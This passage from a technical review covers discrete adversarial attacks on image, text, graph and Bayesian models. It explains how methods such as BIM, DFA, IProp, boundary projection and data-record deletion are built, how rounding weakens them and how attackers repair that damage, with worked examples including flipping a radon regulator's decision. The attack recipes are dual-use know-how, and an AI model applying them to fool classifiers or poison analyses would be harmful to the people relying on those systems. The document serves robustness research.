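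Valid texts were also more useful than relaxed ones for training a defence. HotFlip's success rate was 98 per cent against the ordinary classifier, 87 per cent after training with continuous noise added to the character embeddings, and 69 per cent after training on HotFlip's own texts. The last defence had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same kind of change that the attacker used.

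### When the estimate ranks the wrong change first

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny step, but replacing a letter or flipping an edge takes a full unit step. Suppose an attacker wants to raise this function by changing one of three variables from 0 to 1:

J = 3x − 4x² + y + 0.5z + 1.5z²

| Change | Slope at 0 | Real change in J |
|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 3 | −1 |
| y from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
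| z from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The estimates rank the three changes in reverse order. Raising x increases J until x reaches 0.375, after which J falls and ends below its starting value. Most of the gain from changing z comes in the second half of its step, which the slope at 0 does not reflect.

HotFlip's beam scores are sums of these estimates, so it would rank x first. *MUGEN* uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then computes the exact objective for each candidate. This takes at most K + 1 evaluations per step for a shortlist of K. With a shortlist of two, the search would reject x and choose y. It would find z only with a shortlist of three. Computing the exact objective prevents the attacker from accepting a change that worsens it, but the search still misses good changes that the gradient ranks too low to be tested.

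### Whole-number steps for images

Image attacks can change every pixel at once and still stay on the lattice. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats this step:

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇J))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, α is the step size, and clipping keeps each pixel in range and caps its total change. If α is 1 grey level, a pixel at 130 with a gradient of −0.37 moves to 129. If the cap is also a whole number, every iterate is a valid image.

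Of the 35 methods that Bu and colleagues reviewed, only BIM defined the search in whole numbers, and none of its successful attacks failed after conversion. This result depends on the implementation. By default, the attack library Foolbox follows BIM with a binary search along the line between the original image and the adversarial one, which reintroduces fractions. With that step, 90 per cent of the successful attacks failed after conversion.

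BIM's steps are better suited to limiting the largest change to any value than to limiting L2 distortion. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image by one level produces a step with an L2 length of about 2.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than six times Carlini and Wagner's average distortion for the same network. BIM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can't take a smaller step in a pixel whose gradient is weak.

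### Searching images without gradients

BIM needs the model's gradients, which an attacker limited to queries doesn't have. Some query-based attacks search over directions instead. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) explains that these attacks exploit a common pattern: when the largest change to any pixel is capped, perturbations often push each pixel to the cap. One of them, RayS, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount r. It begins with every pixel moving up, finds the smallest r that fools the model by binary search, and then reverses signs, keeping a reversal if it permits a smaller r. Although the directions are discrete, r is continuous, so the image still needs rounding unless the attacker restricts r to whole pixel levels.

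Bu and colleagues' attack, DFA, searches among whole-number perturbations throughout. It needs the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. For a targeted attack, it gives each perturbation a score of 0 if the classifier chooses the target label, and otherwise 1 minus the target's probability. An untargeted attack uses the second-largest probability instead. The search for the lowest score runs as follows:

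1. Draw five random perturbations whose entries are whole numbers within the cap.
2. Query the classifier, and split the perturbations into the two best and the three worst.
3. Copy one of the two best at random and select a few of its coordinates, ten for ImageNet.
4. At each selected coordinate, compare the copy's value with the values in the worst three. If more of those are higher than lower, reduce the upper limit of the range; otherwise raise the lower limit.
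5. Draw new whole numbers for the selected coordinates from the narrowed ranges.
6. Make three new perturbations in this way, keep the best five of the old and new ones, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the cap is 10, the copy has a value of 4 at some coordinate, and the three worst samples have 9, 7 and −2 there. Two of those values are higher than 4, so the attack sets a new upper limit at random between 4 and 7. If it picks 6, the new value comes from the range −10 to 6. The limits separate good samples from bad ones, and the attack resets them before making the next sample so that it doesn't settle on a small region too early.

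For ImageNet, Bu and colleagues search over a 100 by 100 perturbation and enlarge it to fit the image, which reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 30,000. Enlarging can create fractional values, which must be converted back to whole numbers before the query so that the score is for an image that can be saved to a file.

They compared DFA with attacks that use gradients, on 200 MNIST images and 100 ImageNet images. These are the success rates after conversion to whole numbers, in per cent:

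| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | 97 | 84 | 79 | 9 |
| BIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 88 | 75 | 68 | 24 |
| Carlini–Wagner with greedy search | 100 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| DFA | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time before conversion to discrete values. Its greedy search repaired all the failures on MNIST, but the available code didn't support ImageNet, so the attack's low scores there come from an incomplete version. BIM did slightly better than DFA on ImageNet, which suggests that gradients are still useful when the attacker has them and takes whole-number steps.

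The comparison with other query-based attacks on ImageNet is more favourable to DFA. GenAttack evolves a population of images, while the other three competitors in this table estimate gradients from queries:

| Attack | Untargeted success after conversion | Average queries | Targeted success after conversion | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 5% | 85,368 | 5% | 203,683 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 2,224 | 43% | 14,322 |
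| NES-PGD | 77% | 4,741 | 47% | 13,421 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 4,008 | 84% | 12,369 |
| DFA | 99% | 4,746 | 96% | 12,740 |

The competitors' query counts cover only the search for a real-valued adversarial image, so they understate how many queries a valid one takes. DFA's lead over GenAttack is only 6 images out of 100 in the untargeted test and 12 in the targeted one. DFA also fooled the classifier on all 100 images when Bu and colleagues added a defence that had won a 2017 competition, although they raised the cap from 10 levels to 32 for that test.

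### Exact search on binarised networks

Unlike these searches, mixed-integer programming can show that no attack exists. It finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and proves that no better solution exists. It suits binarised neural networks, whose weights are −1 or +1 and whose neurons output only the sign of a weighted sum. A small change to the input usually leaves every sign the same, so the network's true gradient is zero or undefined.

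Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, give each neuron a variable h, which is 1 if its weighted sum a is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, two constraints connect it to h:

a ≤ U·h and a ≥ L·(1 − h)

When h is 1, these keep a between 0 and U, and when h is 0, they keep it between L and 0. The solver looks for the perturbation that most increases the target label's score relative to the current label's. If the largest achievable difference is not positive, the attacker cannot make the target label win within the cap.

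To avoid testing every combination of signs, solvers relax h to the interval from 0 to 1 and use the relaxed optimum to rule out whole groups of combinations. This relaxation is loose. For a neuron with L = −10, U = 10 and a = −4, h should be 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any value up to 0.6. With many such neurons, the relaxed problem has solutions that look like attacks where none exist, so the solver has to examine far more combinations. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, attribute the difficulty of the standard formulation to this large relaxation gap.

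Finding exact solutions quickly becomes too slow as the network or the cap grows. Khalil and colleagues tested networks that classify MNIST digits with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy. With a cap of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, the solver took an average of 27 seconds for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds for those with two layers of 200. With larger caps, most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds without finishing.

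Khalil and colleagues model the network exactly but let pixels take any real value, so their perturbations may still need rounding. Kim and Luedtke restrict pixels to multiples of 1/q, which gives the usual lattice when q is 255. They also solve small problems one layer at a time to find extra constraints, such as that a neuron's sign cannot change within the cap. This let them verify networks against larger perturbations than earlier integer-programming methods could within a time limit. Other verification tools track upper and lower bounds through the layers and handle much larger networks, but *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions.

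Khalil and colleagues' faster attack, IProp, gives up the guarantee and works backwards through the network:

1. Find the outputs in the last hidden layer that would most favour the target label.
2. Aim for the neurons that already have those outputs plus a few that don't, initially 5 per cent of the layer.
3. Solve for outputs in the previous layer that would produce as many of these as possible, preferring outputs close to the current ones.
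4. Repeat back to the first hidden layer, then solve for a perturbation within the cap.
5. Run the perturbed image through the real network, and keep the perturbation if the score improves.

Each problem covers a single layer, so the solver needs only a few seconds for layers of 100 to 500 neurons. With three minutes for each attack, IProp beat repeated sign steps on nearly every network. The sign steps used a smooth substitute for the neurons' sign function and made little progress after about 30 seconds. IProp usually overtook them a few seconds later, and could do even better when it started from the result of five seconds of sign steps. The substitute's gradients were useful for finding a starting point, although they produced weaker attacks on their own.

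### Greedy search and a trained attack on text

Yang and colleagues compared a search over actual replacements with a relaxed method on three text classifiers. Their search method, the Greedy Attack, masks each position in turn to find the ones that matter most. It then tries every replacement on a list at each chosen position and keeps the one most likely to change the prediction. For a film review padded to 400 words, with two changes and a list of 500 words, this takes 400 + 2 × 500 = 1,400 model evaluations. Their relaxed method, the Gumbel Attack, avoids this search and was faster even when they counted a share of its training time.

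The Greedy Attack's extra evaluations produced stronger attacks. Besides its threefold advantage on film reviews, it reduced a four-way news classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing by changing five characters. The Gumbel Attack came third in that test, behind a method that simply masks the most important characters. On Yahoo! Answers questions, the Gumbel Attack also did worse than a method that chooses positions and replacements by gradient.

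When Yang and colleagues tested the altered film reviews on different models, the Gumbel Attack's changes kept their effect, while the Greedy Attack's lost some of theirs. The Gumbel Attack's changes also misled people slightly less, lowering human accuracy on film reviews by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the Greedy Attack.

These results don't isolate the effect of relaxation, because the Greedy Attack adapts to each text over hundreds of evaluations, while the Gumbel Attack makes its choices in one pass. Guo and colleagues' relaxed attack also adapts to each sentence, and it did better than BERT-Attack's word-by-word search.

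### Local optima, single changes and the cost of evaluations

Zhang and colleagues object that greedy graph attacks are myopic, and the same objection applies to any search that makes one change at a time. Suppose changes A, B and C raise a score by 3, 2 and 0 on their own. Together, A and B raise it by 4, A and C by 3, and B and C by 8. An attacker who needs to raise the score by 6 with two changes, and who makes the best single change first, will choose A and then fail, because no pair that includes A raises the score by more than 4.

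A beam of two would keep both A and B after the first step and then find B and C. It would miss this pair if several other changes looked better than B at the start. Ebrahimi and colleagues found beam search more effective than greedy search, especially when they required high confidence in the wrong label. *MUGEN* also allows a swap, which undoes an earlier change and makes a new one in the same step. Starting from A and B, it could replace A with C. DFA redraws several coordinates at once, and BIM moves every pixel. Like gradient descent on a relaxed problem, all these searches can still stop at a local optimum.

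Without gradients, it is harder to avoid large numbers of evaluations. DFA, for example, uses thousands of queries per image. With gradients, whole-number steps can be faster than relaxing, as Naveiro and colleagues suggest for their greedy integer steps in attacks on Bayesian inference. For tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes FEAT, which ranks the features by influence and then uses a bandit method to decide which changes to test. The bandit method divides its trials between options that have worked well and options it has rarely tried.

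Another remedy is to use the slow search only where it is needed. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAA, an attack that runs a fast gradient method first and then MOEVA, a slower but more effective search. The review of tabular attacks found limited evidence that such combinations consistently outperform strong single methods.

### Recent comparisons of speed and success

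For chat models, the better-performing family of methods has changed over time and depends on the computation available. Comparisons on other models often report running times without giving every method the same amount of time. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, attack networks of scientific papers in which each paper has a list of binary features. They treat the model as linear and allow fractional changes, which gives an explicit formula for the best perturbation. They then flip the features with the highest scores.

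They compared this attack, SepAttack, with Nettack, which chooses real flips greedily, and IG-Attack, which ranks flips by averaging gradients. With five flips to the features of the target paper itself, the results were:

| Attack | Cora: success | Cora: time per target | CiteSeer: success | CiteSeer: time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 5 ms | 19.5% | 12 ms |
| Nettack | 19.5% | 352 ms | 10.5% | 417 ms |
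| IG-Attack | 13.0% | 154 s | 6.0% | 524 s |

SepAttack was the fastest and most successful method, so a shorter time limit would not have helped the other two. Each success rate is an average over five runs on 40 papers, or 200 attempts. SepAttack succeeded 7 more times than Nettack on Cora and 18 more times on CiteSeer.

When the attacker changes only the target paper's features, SepAttack's formula ranks each feature by its weight in the linear model. A gradient-guided search on that model would produce the same ranking, and its first-order estimate would be exact because the model is linear. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using an accurate ranking that is quick to compute than for choosing relaxation instead of discrete search.

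## How much rounding destroys, and how it can be repaired

The advantage of searching only among discrete points depends on how much damage rounding does. Carlini and Wagner expected that rounding pixels to whole levels "will slightly degrade the quality" of an adversarial example. Bu and colleagues checked this by running 20 published attack tools and counting how many of the resulting adversarial images still fooled the classifier once converted to whole-number pixel values.

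### A survey of 20 tools

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some of their successes. Eight lost more than half, and six of those lost more than 70 per cent. These are the results for eight tools that ran on the same 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Tool | Model attacked | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% |
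| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% |
| Decision-based attack | VGG19 | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% |

The decision-based attack uses only the predicted label and moves an adversarial image towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Bandits and NES-PGD both estimate gradients from queries.

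Bu and colleagues picked 100 classes at random and, from each, one photograph that four standard networks all classified correctly. They ran each tool's official code with its default settings and used the tool's own converter to turn real values back into integers. Each attack ran against the model supplied with the tool, or a widely used one if the tool had none.

The attacks in the table can't be ranked against each other, because they faced different models and had different goals. DeepFool, for example, accepts any wrong label, while most of the others aimed for a particular one. Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair. The sample is also small, so the 10 per cent for Carlini and Wagner's attack has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 17 per cent. Some of the other tools were run on different data, in two cases only 20 MNIST digits. Even allowing for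 these limitations, a loss of 90 per cent is large.

The conflict with Carlini and Wagner is smaller than it looks, because the 10 per cent figure almost certainly leaves out Carlini and Wagner's greedy repair search. They described the image after repair, while the survey measured the effect of nearest rounding alone, so it doesn't test their report that the greedy search never failed. Bu and colleagues could run that search only on MNIST, where it greatly reduced the losses without increasing the distortion.

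The effect of rounding also depends on the images. According to Bu and colleagues, the claim of slight degradation is based on experiments with MNIST. In Carlini and Wagner's main results, the mean L2 distortion on MNIST was 1.36 for the easiest wrong label, or about 12 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly. The equivalent figure on Inception v3 was 0.16 of a level, so rounding to the nearest level is a much larger change relative to the attack.

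Bu and colleagues found GitHub discussions in which people who had used the tools without a repair step asked why their adversarial images had stopped working after being saved. They attribute these failures to rounding.

### What half a grey level can do to the score

Nearest rounding moves each pixel value by at most half a level. Let g be the gradient of the margin, with pixels measured in grey levels, and let e be the list of rounding errors. To a first approximation, rounding changes the margin by:

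g·e = Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ

In the worst case, every error is half a level in the direction that hurts the attack. The margin then falls by:

½ Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ½‖g‖₁

This is half the L1 norm of the gradient. An attack with a larger margin still succeeds after any nearest rounding, as long as the linear approximation holds.

The typical change is much smaller. Suppose that the errors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½. Each error then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the sum is Σgᵢ²/12. Its standard deviation is:

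‖g‖₂/√12 ≈ 0.29‖g‖₂

For example, if an image has 10,000 values and each changes the margin by 0.01 per level, rounding lowers the margin by 50 in the worst case and typically changes it by 0.29. A margin of 0.87, three times the typical change, would stay positive after about 99.9 per cent of roundings. For an Inception v3 image with an equally even gradient, the worst case is about 900 times the typical change.

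Attacks that minimise distortion stop as soon as the label changes, so their images lie very close to the decision boundary and a small rounding error can make them fail. Foolbox's binary search also moves BIM's images back to the boundary, which would explain why 90 per cent of them failed after rounding.

If rounding errors were independent, they would be as likely to help an attack as to hurt it, so an attack that stops exactly at the decision boundary should fail about half the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed 90 per cent of the time, and DeepFool failed 77 per cent of the time. Their rounding errors must have systematically hurt them.

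### Why changes under half a level vanish

A pixel that an attack moves from 130 to 130.4 rounds back to 130. The rounding error of −0.4 exactly cancels the attack's change, so the error depends on the attack. If every change in an image is smaller than half a level, rounding returns the original image, no matter how many pixels the attack changed.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Assume that the margin is linear, that the attack takes the shortest route to the boundary, and that the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve. The shortest route changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so the large changes fall on the pixels that matter most. The share of the attack's effect that survives nearest rounding then depends only on the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

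| Root-mean-square change, in levels | Values that change after rounding | Share of the effect that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 9.6% | 66% |
| 0.50 | 32% | 98.6% |
| 1.00 | 62% | over 99.9% |

The first row corresponds to Carlini and Wagner's average for the easiest label on Inception v3. For a random target, their average distortion was 0.96, or about 0.47 of a level per value, and rounding preserves nearly 98 per cent of the effect. An attack with no margin fails if it loses even 2 per cent, so the model predicts failure in both cases. Some real attacks survive, probably because real gradients are more uneven than a bell curve and the optimiser doesn't always stop exactly at the boundary.

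Large rounding errors do little harm when an adversarial example lies far enough past the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign attack often produces such examples because it takes one large step. Bu and colleagues ran it on 10,000 MNIST digits with a step of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is 76.5 levels. Every pixel that moved by the full step landed exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding it produced the largest possible error. The success rate still fell only from 98.61 to 98.58 per cent, a loss of three images in 10,000.

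Changing the step to 76/255 removed even this small loss, because every pixel then moved by exactly 76 levels and needed no rounding. The success rate was 98.55 per cent both before and after conversion. The original step achieved 98.58 per cent after rounding, so removing the loss didn't make the attack stronger.

The loss from rounding also depends on the model. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, observe that networks such as ResNet-18 are so vulnerable that the perturbation is a weak signal, which rounding partly destroys. Because rounding is most likely to erase tiny perturbations, an attack without a repair step can make a vulnerable network look robust.

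### Adding margin

The simplest repair is to make the attack overshoot, which in Carlini and Wagner's attack means raising the confidence parameter κ. If independent rounding errors were the only problem, this would add negligible distortion. Offsetting three times the typical change caused by rounding would require moving 0.87 of a level further along the gradient, or about 0.003 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with an average distortion of 0.32.

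Making up for changes that rounding erases requires a much larger attack. In the bell-curve model, an attack with a root-mean-square change of 0.16 of a level must grow to about 1.75 times its original size for enough of it to survive rounding. The L2 distortion of the rounded image is then about 0.54 instead of 0.32.

Bu and colleagues tried to reduce the losses by changing the settings of nine tools, without modifying their code. Depending on the tool, they fixed the step size, allowed a larger overall perturbation or required more confidence in the wrong label. Only three improved. Carlini and Wagner's attack improved with higher confidence, NES-PGD with fixed steps, and the decision-based attack with fixed steps or larger perturbations. The improvements required more distortion or more queries, and no setting eliminated the rounding error.

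Higher confidence did not help ZOO's adversarial examples survive rounding, and larger perturbations did not help those from DeepFool or L-BFGS. A setting that increases the overall perturbation doesn't necessarily increase the margin, because an optimiser that uses the extra room only to search for a closer example still stops at the decision boundary.

### Rounding during the search

If an attack rounds only at the end, no later step can correct the damage. Zhang and colleagues' *Walking on the Edge* introduces boundary projection, an attack that rounds after every iteration. The next gradient is then computed on the rounded image, and later steps can compensate for what rounding undid.

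The attack first takes steps of increasing size along the gradient until the label changes. This takes about three of 20 iterations on ImageNet. It then spends the remaining iterations reducing the distortion:

1. If the current image fools the classifier, aim for a slightly smaller distortion while moving along the boundary, at right angles to the gradient of the classification loss.
2. If it doesn't, allow a slightly larger distortion and move along the gradient to get back across the boundary.
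3. Adjust the length of the step to allow for rounding, round the result, and repeat.

The adjustment is necessary because rounding can lengthen, shorten or erase a step. When the image is already adversarial, the attack searches for a multiple of the step that keeps the planned length after rounding. When the image isn't adversarial, the attack scales any step with an L2 length below 0.1 up to 0.1, because rounding a shorter step would probably return the same image. For instance, it multiplies a step of length 0.04 by 2.5.

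Zhang and colleagues compared three versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3. All three fooled the classifier every time, with these average L2 distortions:

| When the attack rounds | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Once at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| After every iteration | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every iteration, with adjusted steps | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rounding during the search reduced the distortion by about 70 per cent at 20 iterations, and adjusting the steps reduced it by another 15 per cent. More iterations barely helped the version that rounded at the end, which suggests that rounding, rather than the search, determined its distortion.

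The figure of 1.44 is odd, because nearest rounding erases small changes, so it should shrink a small perturbation and make some attacks fail. Dropping the fraction instead could explain the figure. A pixel moved from 130 to 129.9 would fall to 129, while one moved to 130.1 would return to 130. If half of the 268,203 values had moved down slightly, each of those would fall by a full level, and the L2 distortion would be √134,102/255, or 1.44. This would also explain why no attack failed, because dropping the fraction enlarges every small downward change the attack made.

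Zhang and colleagues mention that other attacks often drop the fraction, but say they measure distortion after rounding to the nearest level, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the first row of the table shows the damage from a bad rounding rule rather than from rounding late. The measured benefit of adjusting the steps doesn't depend on this, because both versions compared round at every iteration.

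An earlier attack, DDN, had already rounded at every iteration. It reduces the allowed distortion by 5 per cent whenever the image fools the classifier and raises it by 5 per cent whenever it doesn't. On ImageNet, boundary projection reached a lower distortion in 20 iterations (0.35) than DDN in 100 (0.43). But on CIFAR-10 with 100 iterations, DDN did better, with a distortion of 0.21 and no failures, compared with 0.30 and a 3 per cent failure rate for boundary projection. Carlini and Wagner's attack did much worse than both on ImageNet, at 1.70, but it had only 100 gradient computations instead of the many thousands it normally uses.

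### Choosing which way to round each pixel

Rounding can also be treated as an optimisation problem. Bonnet and colleagues take the real-valued result of any attack and decide whether to round each pixel up or down. They want the image that is hardest to detect as altered among those that fool the classifier, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

They simplify the problem with one gradient and a single number λ, which sets how much importance to give to fooling the classifier:

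1. List the allowed whole-number changes for each pixel. With two options, a change of 0.4 can become 0 or 1.
2. Assign a cost to each option according to how easy the change would be to detect.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much each option would add to the margin.
4. For a trial value of λ, choose the option for each pixel that has the lowest cost minus λ times its contribution to the margin.
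5. Run the resulting image through the network. Lower λ if the image fools it, raise λ if not, and repeat.

The fourth step is fast because it treats every pixel separately. It can do this only because the gradient gives a linear estimate of the margin. Bonnet and colleagues call this estimate crude, and the fifth step guards against its errors by testing each candidate on the real network.

The costs come from steganography. In one version, changing a pixel by ℓ levels costs ℓ²/σ², where σ² estimates how much the image naturally varies around that pixel. Changes therefore cost less in textured areas than in smooth ones. If gᵢ is the gradient of the margin at pixel i, the best change is the whole number closest to:

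λgᵢσᵢ²/2

If this falls outside the allowed options, the method takes the nearest allowed one. Above a certain λ, every pixel has reached the end of its list of options, so raising λ further has no effect. The attacker can then allow more options per pixel.

Suppose three pixels have gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the attack needs to raise the score by at least 2.05. The relaxed attack changes them by 0.8, −0.4 and 0.2 levels. The table gives the cost when all three pixels have σ² = 1, and again when the third lies in a textured area with σ² = 4:

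| Change | Rise in score | Succeeds? | Cost, equal pixels | Cost, third pixel textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.4, 0.2), relaxed | 2.1 | yes, but not allowed | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0, 0), nearest rounding | 2.0 | no | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 3.0 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 | yes | 2 | 1.25 |

With equal pixels, raising λ just above 1 changes the second pixel and gives (1, −1, 0). When the third pixel is textured, a λ just above 0.5 gives (1, 0, 1), which works with a lower penalty. In both cases the method rounds a pixel away from its nearest level because doing so keeps the attack working.

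When every pixel has the same σ², distortion is measured as squared L2 distance, and the formula scales the gradient and rounds it to the nearest integer. If the margin were linear, no whole-number attack could achieve the same rise in score with less distortion. The estimate of 0.54 in the bell-curve model is therefore close to the lowest distortion that any whole-number attack could reach there. The difference from 0.32 is a relaxation gap, which no choice of rounding directions can remove.

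Bonnet and colleagues tested their method with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used another 17,000 for training. They applied it to the results of three attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, and compared it with an earlier repair method that aimed only for low L2 distortion. They also included DDN, which needs no repair because its images already have whole-number pixels. They conclude that steganography helps an attacker hide adversarial changes more than its detection tools help a defender find them.

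### Rounding copies of data records

Rounding is coarser when the variables count copies of data records, because rounding a value between 0 and 1 means either deleting a record or keeping it. Naveiro and colleagues study this problem in attacks on Bayesian analysis, which combines data with prior assumptions to produce a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, called the posterior. The attacker wants to move some feature of the posterior, such as the mean of one regression coefficient, to a chosen target.

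If wᵢ is the number of copies of record i, the attacker can make at most B changes in total, counting deletions and extra copies, and can't keep more than L copies of any record:

Σᵢ |wᵢ − 1| ≤ B and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ L

The simplest version of the objective F is the squared difference between the posterior average and the target. Another version compares the whole posterior with a target distribution. When the weights are real-valued, the derivative of a posterior average with respect to a record's weight equals the covariance between the quantity being averaged and the record's log-likelihood. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient from posterior samples, without a formula for the posterior.

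After relaxing and optimising the weights, the main attack rounds them to the closest set of integer weights within the budget. Rounding each weight separately could exceed the budget. Suppose the budget B is 3 and the relaxed weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 1.9, with every other weight at 1. The changes are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 3. All four are greater than one half, so rounding each weight to the nearest integer would make four changes, one more than the budget allows.

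Naveiro and colleagues keep the whole-number part of every change and calculate how many more changes the budget allows. They then complete the changes with the largest fractional parts, provided those parts exceed one half. In the example, this completes the changes of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and cancels the one of 0.6. The final weights are 0, 1, 0 and 2.

This rule can also erase an attack, just as rounding erases small pixel changes. With the same budget, the attacker could lower the weights of ten records from 1 to 0.7. The changes sum to 3, but none exceeds one half, so the rule returns all ten weights to 1 and restores the original data.

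Naveiro and colleagues bound the rounding loss using smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient of the objective can change. If w is the relaxed solution, ŵ is the rounded one and ξ is that limit, then:

F(ŵ) − F(w) ≤ ∇F(w)·(ŵ − w) + (ξ/2)‖ŵ − w‖²

The first term on the right is the linear effect of rounding, like g·e for pixels. It can be nonzero at the relaxed optimum because the objective may still have been falling when the search reached the budget limit. The second term accounts for curvature. If 20 weights each move by 0.3, the squared distance is 1.8, so with ξ = 0.1 the curvature adds at most 0.09.

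The bound is small when few weights are fractional or when all of them are close to integers. It would be much less useful for photographs, where independent rounding errors on 268,203 values have an average squared length of about 22,000. In practice ξ is also unknown, so the attacker can use the bound to understand what makes rounding safe but not to predict how much damage it will do.

The bound also compares the rounded attack only with w, the relaxed point that the search reached. If F is convex and w minimises it, no integer attack can have a lower objective than w, so the right-hand side also limits how far the rounded attack's objective is from that of the best integer attack. But F is not convex in general, and the paper's convergence theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point. That guarantee is for an iterate chosen at random, while the attack rounds the last one.

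### Rounded weights against integer steps

To test how much rounding weakens the attack in practice, Naveiro and colleagues compared the rounded attack with two that keep whole-number weights throughout. The one-shot attack computes the gradient once, on the original data, and makes the B changes ranked highest by that gradient. The iterative attack makes one change at a time and recomputes the gradient after each. They ran the rounded attack with both plain gradient descent and Adam.

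The main experiment used 200 simulated observations and a regression with two correlated predictors. The attacker tried to move the posterior mean of the first coefficient from about 2 to 0, with budgets from 0 to 100 changes and at most two copies of each record. Naveiro and colleagues repeated each attack ten times because the gradient estimates are random.

The two rounded attacks and the iterative integer attack reached similar objective values. With 100 changes, all three moved the coefficient's mean almost exactly to 0, although the integer attack varied more between runs at large budgets. The one-shot attack levelled off at a much worse value because its ranking is based on the original data and becomes outdated as changes accumulate. Rounding therefore did little harm in this experiment, and updating the gradient mattered more than allowing fractional weights during optimisation.

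The rounding loss became visible when the predictors were more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, the relaxed solution reached the target, but the rounded one overshot it at large budgets. The overshoot mattered because the attacker wanted a particular value, rather than just needing to cross a boundary.

Relaxing had a clearer advantage on real data. Naveiro and colleagues analysed 152 soil samples from the banks of the Meuse, where frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels. The attacker could only delete samples and aimed to reduce the estimated effect of flooding to zero. Both rounded attacks came close with 20 deletions, while the iterative integer attack needed 30 and the one-shot attack did not come close even with 40. In one of the best runs with 20 deletions, the estimated effect fell from 0.42 to 0.05. At larger budgets, rounding again caused some overshoot.

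An attack on a decision can leave room for errors of this kind. In a third experiment, a regulator used radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needed radon-reduction work. The work cost 2,000 and the expected health cost of doing nothing was about 2,188, so the regulator would order it. The attacker wanted to bring the expected health cost below 2,000 by deleting records from other counties, and aimed for 1,950 to leave a margin of 50. After rounding, the attack deleted seven homes and lowered the expected health cost only to 1,976. This missed the target by 26 but was still below 2,000, so the decision changed.

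## Whether gradients between discrete points can be trusted

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients to decide how to change a pixel, a word or an edge. Two faults can make those gradients unreliable. A change of variables such as tanh or softmax can shrink the gradient until the optimiser barely moves, even when the model responds strongly to the input. The model can also respond differently to fractional inputs than to discrete ones, so the gradient may be large but point the wrong way. A better optimiser can make up for much of the shrinkage, but it can't correct the model's misleading response.

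### How tanh flattens near black and white

The tanh attack writes each pixel as x = (tanh(w) + 1)/2. The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − tanh²(w), and tanh(w) equals 2x − 1, so the pixel changes with w at the rate:

dx/dw = ½(1 − (2x − 1)²) = 2x(1 − x)

This slope is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.0078 at level 1. It is zero at levels 0 and 255, where w is infinite.

In plain gradient descent, the slope scales both the step in w and the pixel's movement for a given step in w, so its effect is squared. The slope at level 1 is 64 times smaller than at mid-grey, so a pixel there moves about 4,100 times more slowly for the same pixel gradient.

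Carlini and Wagner avoid infinite values of w by replacing the scale of ½ with ½ + ε. If the attacker centres the formula on mid-grey, as x = ½ + (½ + ε)·tanh(w), a black pixel has a finite w and a slope of about 2ε. With an ε of one millionth, the attack can start, but the gradient at black is still tiny. An ε just under half a grey level raises the slope to about 0.004. Pixels can then go slightly out of range, but rounding to the nearest grey level always brings them back.

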